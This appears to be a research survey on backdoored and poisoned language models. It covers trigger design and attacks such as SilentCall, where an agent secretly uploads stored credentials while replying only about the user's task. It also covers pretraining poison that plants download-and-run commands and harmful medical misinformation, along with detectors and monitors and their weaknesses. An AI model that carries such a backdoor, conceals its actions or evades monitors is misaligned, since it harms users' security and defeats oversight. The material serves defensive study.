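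Anyone who tries enough words can find a plain trigger word, but finding a valid signature without the secret key would require breaking the signature scheme. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. The two models must therefore have almost identical accuracy, and choosing new inputs based on earlier answers doesn't help a tester. Seeing inputs that activate the backdoor also doesn't help an outsider construct another one.

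The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Reading the model's code does not help a tester find an input on which the two models differ, but it may reveal that a backdoor exists, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checking routine. They therefore claim only that a tester who can query the model but not look inside it cannot detect the backdoor.

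Their second result covers testers who can see a network's full weights and training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks with one hidden layer. These networks start from random numbers, which the malicious firm replaces with numbers that contain a hidden pattern. It carries out the rest of the training honestly. Assuming that certain problems about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, even with this access.

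### How far the result applies to language models

Neither proof shows that today's poisoned text generators are undetectable. Loan applications contain numbers that can change slightly without anyone noticing, whereas a signature in a written prompt might look like nonsense. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to language models by hiding the signal in ordinary-looking text, but its construction is purely theoretical and needs stronger assumptions.

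The attackers in these proofs also have more power than someone who plants training examples, because they can edit the finished model or choose the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably not meet their strictest standard, because existing defences can find statistical traces of it.

Kaneko gives a more general reason. In most attacks on language models, the model learns the hidden rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels on the planted examples. In such attacks, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too complicated for the defender to learn this way, the attacker could not have taught it to the model either.

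Kaneko tested this with secret rules about lists of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. Under the first rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the second, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives the results with 10,000 triggered examples; 0.50 is chance.

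| Secret rule | Attacker's model on new lists | Defender's reconstruction on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Weighted sum | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

The models reached an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on the weighted-sum examples they had trained on, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Keeping the first rule secret was not enough to protect it, and the second rule was too hard to install.

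This result helps defenders only if they have more than clean scores. Kaneko's defender starts with thousands of inputs labelled as triggered or not. Someone testing a downloaded model on clean text has no triggered examples, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not by itself provide representative ones. In one experiment, an existing method for recovering triggers from a model provided good enough examples when the trigger was one or two fixed strings. It needed more examples as the number of required strings grew, and it usually failed with ten.

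### What a changed score shows

If a poisoned model's clean score differs from that of matched clean models by more than the variation between training runs, something about its training changed its average behaviour on clean inputs, but the score does not identify what. The derivation of the quadratic law does not depend on the extra text being malicious. Q(θ) could be the loss on legal contracts or computer code, and the same algebra would give the same kind of damage.

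Even without poison, fine-tuning a general model on a narrow set of documents moves its parameters towards those documents and may make it worse at everything else. This effect can be larger than the poison's. The copy of Llama that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned without poison lost more accuracy on science questions than the poisoned copy. Kaneko kept clean data in the majority during fine-tuning to limit this drift.

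Routine cleaning of the training data also changes scores. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes more than 2,000 models trained on 23 versions of a dataset. Removing duplicates, filtering out low-quality text and rewriting documents all changed the fitted relationship between a model's performance and its size and training data. Two developers who filter the same web pages differently should therefore expect different perplexities on clean data, even if neither has poisoned the training set.

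Even comparison with a matched clean model does not completely isolate the backdoor's effect on perplexity. In the experiments by Halder and colleagues, the poisoned and clean models trained on the same total number of tokens, so every planted token replaced a clean one. If 10% more clean text lowered perplexity by 1%, then losing 1% of the clean text would raise it by roughly 0.1%, whatever the attacker put in its place. The French replies may also have raised perplexity, since a small model that learns some French has less capacity left for English.

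To separate these effects, a third model could be trained on the same amount of French as the poisoned model, but in ordinary documents with no trigger. If its clean perplexity matched the poisoned model's, the increase would come from the French text and the missing English, and the backdoor would have no measurable effect on clean perplexity.

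## Benchmark suites and leakage counts in studies of 2025 and 2026

Newer poisoning studies often show that a poisoned model looks normal by running it on benchmarks (sets of questions with known answers) instead of measuring ROUGE or perplexity. Many also count leakage directly. Benchmarks cover far more skills than one summarisation dataset, and leakage barely affects ROUGE and perplexity. But both tests use inputs without the trigger, so two models that agree on every clean input will still get the same results.

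### Thirty-six benchmark scores and no poems

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which a whole task replaces the secret trigger. The attacker wants the model to insert chosen content, such as the year 1997 or the word "Guatemala", into everything it writes for one task, such as composing a poem from a title, and to behave normally on all other tasks. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples, a poison rate of about 1%.

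The study tested 16 versions of the attack. The planted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name, either one fixed item or any member of the category, and each planted poem mentioned it once or five times. Averaged over all versions and models, the content appeared in 38.8% of new poems. With the most effective version for each model, the rate ranged from 57.1% for Mistral-7B to 91.5% for Qwen-3-8B.

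Sun and colleagues tested for damage using the version that plants "1997" five times per poem, which succeeded on 64.5% of new poems on average. They ran each poisoned model and its original on MMLU, HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible ending to a short description) and ARC-Challenge (hard science questions).

| Benchmark | Average change after poisoning | Largest change | Models that scored higher after poisoning |
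|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.4 points | −1.4 | 3 of 12 |
| HellaSwag | −0.2 points | −2.4 | 5 of 12 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.9 points | +3.4 | 9 of 12 |

The average absolute change across the 36 scores was 1.0 point. The largest change, 3.4 points, was an improvement. The poisoned model scored higher in 16 cases according to the paper's text, but in 17 according to its table.

These figures compare each poisoned model with the same model before fine-tuning, so they combine the effects of the 10 planted examples and the 1,000 ordinary ones. The paper's definition of a successful attack requires output comparable to that of a model trained only on clean data, but the benchmark test includes no such model.

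Comparing strong and weak attacks is more informative. Most of the experiments trained adapters, but the researchers also fine-tuned all the weights of three models. The average attack success rate was about 43% with adapters and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, yet no benchmark score moved by more than 2.4 points in either case. Qwen-2-7B even scored slightly higher on MMLU with adapters (72.1) than with full fine-tuning (71.7).

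All three benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which helps explain why they show so little. A tester who asked one of the benchmarked models for ten poems would find "1997" in six or seven of them, on average, and would probably notice the repetition. The benchmarks miss the attack because none of them includes a prompt for a poem, but a more varied test could detect it.

Sun and colleagues also measured leakage by having each model complete 500 examples from 50 other tasks and searching the outputs for the planted content. On average, 0.47% of outputs contained it, or two to three in 500. The abstract reports leakage below 0.5%, which is true of the overall average but not of every model. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.33% and 1.38%, and the worst single version leaked in 6.6% of outputs. The search matched only exact words, so it would not count "Guatemalan" as a leak of "Guatemala".

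### A backdoor that waits for a date

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained matched clean models. They attacked agents, language models that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The trigger is the year 2026 in the system message, the background information that software gives a model before the user's request. When the trigger is present, the agent runs the command the user needs and a second one that uploads the machine's stored credentials to the attacker. Its reply mentions only the work the user asked for.

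The training data consisted of 3,181 ordinary conversations and a poisoned copy of each, and the matched clean models trained on the ordinary half. The researchers made three poisoned versions each of the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, one with fine-tuning only and two with reinforcement learning added. When set to always choose their most likely output, all six poisoned models ran the malicious command on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of clean ones.

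Because this trigger is a future date rather than a rare input, a buyer who tested the agent in 2025 with the real date would see only clean behaviour, however many requests the test contained. The same test a year later would set off the backdoor.

On 18 benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models averaged between 55.4 and 56.1, against 56.0 for the clean control. The smaller poisoned models averaged 45.5 to 46.2, down from the original model's 52.1. Their clean control fell further, to 44.9, so the drop is not evidence of damage from poisoning.

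Pallakonda and colleagues examined four of these benchmarks separately because those four test safety or factual accuracy and might show a change in a model's general behavior. The table compares the clean controls with the poisoned models that received only fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Subject | 8B, clean | 8B, poisoned | 4B, clean | 4B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 55.3 | 55.6 | 52.0 | 48.5 |
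| BBQ | Social bias in answers | 92.3 | 84.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| XSTest | Needless refusals | 84.0 | 86.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 35.4 | 33.0 | 28.7 | 25.5 |

At the larger size, poisoning changed the TruthfulQA score by only 0.3 points. The original model had scored 67.0, so fine-tuning of any kind hurt the score far more than the poison did. XSTest scores rose after poisoning, the opposite of what a defender would look for. The one large gap, on BBQ, mostly disappeared in the smaller model. The researchers conclude that these benchmarks cannot separate poisoned models from clean ones, because they measure average behaviour and the backdoor changes behaviour only when its trigger is present.

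That explains why the benchmarks do not expose the malicious command. But the paper also says that everywhere else "the poisoned model is the clean model", and its full results do not quite support this. On HellaSwag, the poisoned model with only fine-tuning scored 69.5 against the control's 74.2 at the larger size, and 56.6 against 67.3 at the smaller. The versions with reinforcement learning scored about the same, but they started from the same fine-tuned models, so they are not independent evidence. The poisoned models also trained on twice as many conversations, and with only one control of each size, chance is hard to rule out. Something about the poisoned training may well have lowered HellaSwag scores, but a defender without the control could not have known what score to expect.

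Training loss was no better at revealing the backdoor. In a further 161 runs, the researchers varied the numbers of poisoned and clean conversations. Four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with training losses between 0.274 and 0.281 (perplexities between 1.316 and 1.324), but their attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The loss was averaged over the whole training mixture, including the trigger and the malicious command, yet it still did not show whether the model had learned the backdoor.

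In the same runs, backdoors leaked more often when poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones. Of the working backdoors, 31 of 36 fired on at most 2% of clean requests when there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned conversations were in the majority. With just 795 clean conversations, the median working backdoor fired on 94% of clean requests, which anyone using the agent would soon notice.

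### Three detectors and the access they need

Pallakonda and colleagues also built three detectors that did catch the attack. Unlike the trigger search for length backdoors, these detectors do not look for the trigger.

| Detector | What the defender needs | Result on poisoned cases | Result on clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | The agent's commands and conversations | Flagged all 3,181 malicious commands | Flagged 1.73% of 6,826 legitimate commands |
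| High-temperature probing | The model's weights and a way to recognise a malicious command | Flagged 6 of 6 models | Flagged 0 of 2 models |
| Weight audit | The weights, the base model and a matched clean model | Weights moved 1.46 and 2.20 times as far as the control's | No false-alarm rate |

The runtime monitor checks each command before it runs. A small classifier first labels the command safe, warning or critical. On its own, the classifier marked every malicious command as critical, but also 16.35% of legitimate ones. A larger language model then uses the conversation to check whether the user's request justifies each critical command. With the open model Qwen3.5-2B in this role, detection stayed at 100% and false alarms fell to 1.73%. GPT-5-nano lowered them to 0.67% but took nearly four times as long.

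A judge can also make the monitor worse. The smallest judge, Qwen3.5-0.8B, cleared two malicious commands that the classifier had caught. In both conversations, the user was asking about credentials for the same cloud storage service, so an upload to that service looked relevant.

All 3,181 malicious commands were the same command in different conversations, so the 100% detection rate shows that the monitor recognises this command in any context, but is little evidence about other commands. At a false positive rate of 1.73%, an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would set off about 17 false alarms. Still, the monitor has an advantage over any test on clean data because it runs while the agent is in real use, where it can process inputs that contain the trigger and stop the command in time.

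High-temperature probing tests for leakage by raising the temperature, which makes a model pick tokens other than the most likely one more often. At a temperature of 0, the poisoned models ran the malicious command on 0.0% to 0.6% of clean requests. At 2.0, they ran it on 2.1% to 4.1%, while the clean controls never produced it in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. The test flags a model if its rate at 2.0 exceeds 0.5% over 3,000 trials.

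The two groups are far apart, but two clean models are too few to estimate how often the rule would flag a clean model. The researchers also knew the command and counted leaks by searching for its text. They suggest that a real defender could use the monitor's classifier instead, but they have not tested this on other commands. This may be difficult, because a classifier that wrongly flags 16% of legitimate commands would produce several times as many false alarms as there are leaks to find. Even the full monitor's rate of 1.73% is close to the weakest signal.

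The weight audit measures how far fine-tuning moved the model from its base. For each block of weights, it computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the values before and after fine-tuning, and it keeps the highest result from any block. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned model scored 0.0067 and its clean control 0.0030. At 8 billion, the poisoned model scored 0.0410 and its clean control 0.0280. A fixed threshold would fail here because the clean 8-billion-parameter model moved further than the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one.

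The audit therefore depends entirely on its control, which in this experiment trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half. A repository could build that control only if it had already found the poisoned data. It could train a control on similar data instead, but the researchers have not tested how close the match has to be. They compared models after equal numbers of training steps and found the same gap, so longer training does not explain it. Adding a second set of harmless data might produce the same gap, since any new data can change the weights.

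### When zero leakage means little

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* has the lowest leakage of these studies and also shows most clearly how little a low count can establish. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain models from scratch, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. The trigger was either a file path containing the word "anthropic" or a string of ten Japanese full stops. The target output was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website.

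Some planted documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. Others showed sample conversations in which an assistant followed it. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each triggered request. The next table gives the results for the largest models, which have 4 billion parameters, after all training.

| Planted documents | Trigger | Success, share of all answers | Success, at least one of 32 answers | Leakage on the clean test set |
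|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose statements | File path | 50.9% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Prose statements | Full stops | 1.8% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Sample conversations | File path | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Sample conversations | Full stops | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| None | Either | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The leakage count in the last column is zero for a backdoor that works half the time, one that hardly works, one that failed completely and an unpoisoned model. A successful hidden attack should produce zero leakage, so a count of zero is not evidence against such an attack. It only rules out a clumsy attack, such as those in the *SilentCall* models with too little clean data.

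If a test produces no leaks in n independent trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. With 32 answers to each of the 300 requests in the clean test set, this bound would be 3 ÷ 9,600, or about 0.03%. In practice it would be somewhat higher, because answers to the same request resemble one another.

The choice of clean requests matters more. On a second clean test set, made of the full-stop prompts with the trigger removed, some models did leak, in up to 0.06% of answers. The researchers excluded requests to download, install or bootstrap software from that set because these might produce the command without the trigger. This makes attack success easier to interpret, but it removes the clean requests most likely to leak. The paper gives no leakage rate for the file-path trigger on setup requests with another company's name in the path. Such near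 misses could reveal behaviour that an ordinary clean test set does not, as the synonyms of "briefly" did for the length backdoor.

### A stealth score based on leakage

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, measure the leakage of words that a clean model also uses. Their stealth score is based on the difference from a matched clean model. The attack, taken from an earlier benchmark, makes a model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, when the user adds "What do you think?" to a question. The attacker plants about 10% of the training data.

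Let f be the share of answers that mention the subject. Then

stealth score = 1 − |f(poisoned model, no trigger) − f(clean model)|

attack success = f(poisoned model, with trigger) − f(clean model)

For OLMo-1B and Tesla, attack success was 34.2% and the stealth score 83.2%. Suppose the clean model mentions Tesla in 1% of its answers. The poisoned model then mentions it in 35.2% of answers with the trigger and 17.8% without it, since

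1 − |0.178 − 0.010| = 0.832

A score of 83% means that the model mentions Tesla in about one extra answer in six when the trigger is absent, which is half the effect of the trigger itself.

| Model and subject | Attack success | Stealth score | Change without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, Tesla | 34.2% | 83.2% | 16.8 points |
| Qwen1.5-4B, immigration | 33.6% | 99.2% | 0.8 points |
| Qwen1.5-4B, Starbucks | 8.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |
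| Gemma2-2B, immigration | 1.3% | 100% | 0.0 points |

The first two attacks have different scores because they leak very different amounts, though they are almost equally successful. The last three have similar scores, though they range from strong to almost useless.

The score compares how often the two models mention the subject overall, so it can also miss a change in which answers mention it. If a clean model names Tesla in 5% of answers, all about electric cars, and a poisoned model names it in 5% of answers, all about cooking, the stealth score is a perfect 100%. Comparing the two models question by question would show the difference.

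Ghitu and Wicker propose a defence that does not depend on finding the poison. They split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every token. A planted example can corrupt only the model that trained on it. If the leading token has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, an attacker who altered k examples cannot change the result as long as

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

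A variant of this calculation covers attacks that aim at a particular harmful output. When 500 models vote on which software tool to use, an attacker would need to alter at least 249 of 50,000 examples to change the median test answer to another valid tool call. The calculation uses the votes on the actual prompt, so it needs no representative test set, but it takes 150 seconds per answer on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. The paper lists triggered backdoors among the open problems.

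### Poison that needs no trigger

A backdoor causes harm on triggered inputs, which a clean test set leaves out. Other poisoning affects answers to ordinary questions about a particular subject, so a tester can find the harm by asking about that subject.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Their supplementary information shows that they poisoned some medical concepts and kept others as controls. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a poison rate of 0.001% raised harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. The test prompts were adversarial but did not rely on a secret phrase, so a patient who asked about a poisoned subject could also receive a harmful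 answer.

A benchmark average dilutes harm confined to one subject, just as a ROUGE average dilutes a leak. If five of a medical benchmark's 1,000 questions cover the poisoned subject and the poison makes a model fail three of them, its score falls by 0.3 points. At the same error rate, its score on a 200-question test of that subject alone would fall by 60 points.

An increase of 4.8% is still hard to detect with a direct test. If the increase is in percentage points, and a clean model gives harmful answers to 10% of the prompts, a researcher would have to judge almost 1,000 answers from each model for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Checking 50 answers from a single model would reveal very little.

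Benchmarks sometimes detect poison of this kind. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on short texts about 52 facts, with some texts giving a false version, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. The poison rates were far higher than in the medical study because the extra training text covered only these facts. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the texts were false, 27% to 33% when 50% were false, and more than 55% when 90% or more were false.

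TruthfulQA scores hardly changed. The benchmark tests truthfulness on its own questions, and the poison concerned other facts. Scores on TruthfulQA and a second benchmark, for helpful and harmless answers, showed no significant change in six of eight conditions. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, fell sharply in every condition, while those of a control trained on unpoisoned text declined only modestly. Scores on a logic benchmark rose in the largest model. A defender could not have predicted from the benchmarks' names which scores would change.

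Churina and colleagues tested the planted facts much as Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested planted beliefs, by comparing the probabilities of two opposing answers:

ΔLL = ln p(true answer) − ln p(false answer)

If a model gives "puck" a probability of 0.2 and "ball" 0.5, ΔLL is −0.92, and the negative sign means that the false answer is more probable. At the lowest poison rate, the average ΔLL over all questions stayed positive, although it had already turned negative for some facts. A defender without the list of poisoned facts would have to choose which facts to check.

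Alber and colleagues propose getting around that problem by checking the medical statements in a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Like the runtime monitor for agents, this method examines output while the model is in use, and the defender does not need a clean model, the training data or the attacker's chosen phrases. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends such checks to developers and health systems, on the grounds that benchmark scores alone cannot be a primary signal of safety.

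The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful output (its recall) and had an F1 of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of 80.3%, but *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives 81.3%, possibly a misprint. At either precision, about one in five flags was a false alarm.

As with the detector for length backdoors, the share of flags that are wrong rises when real cases are rare. If half of the test material was harmful, the screen must have flagged about 23% of the harmless half. If the same screen were applied to a model whose output is harmful only 5% of the time, more than four in five flags would be wrong.
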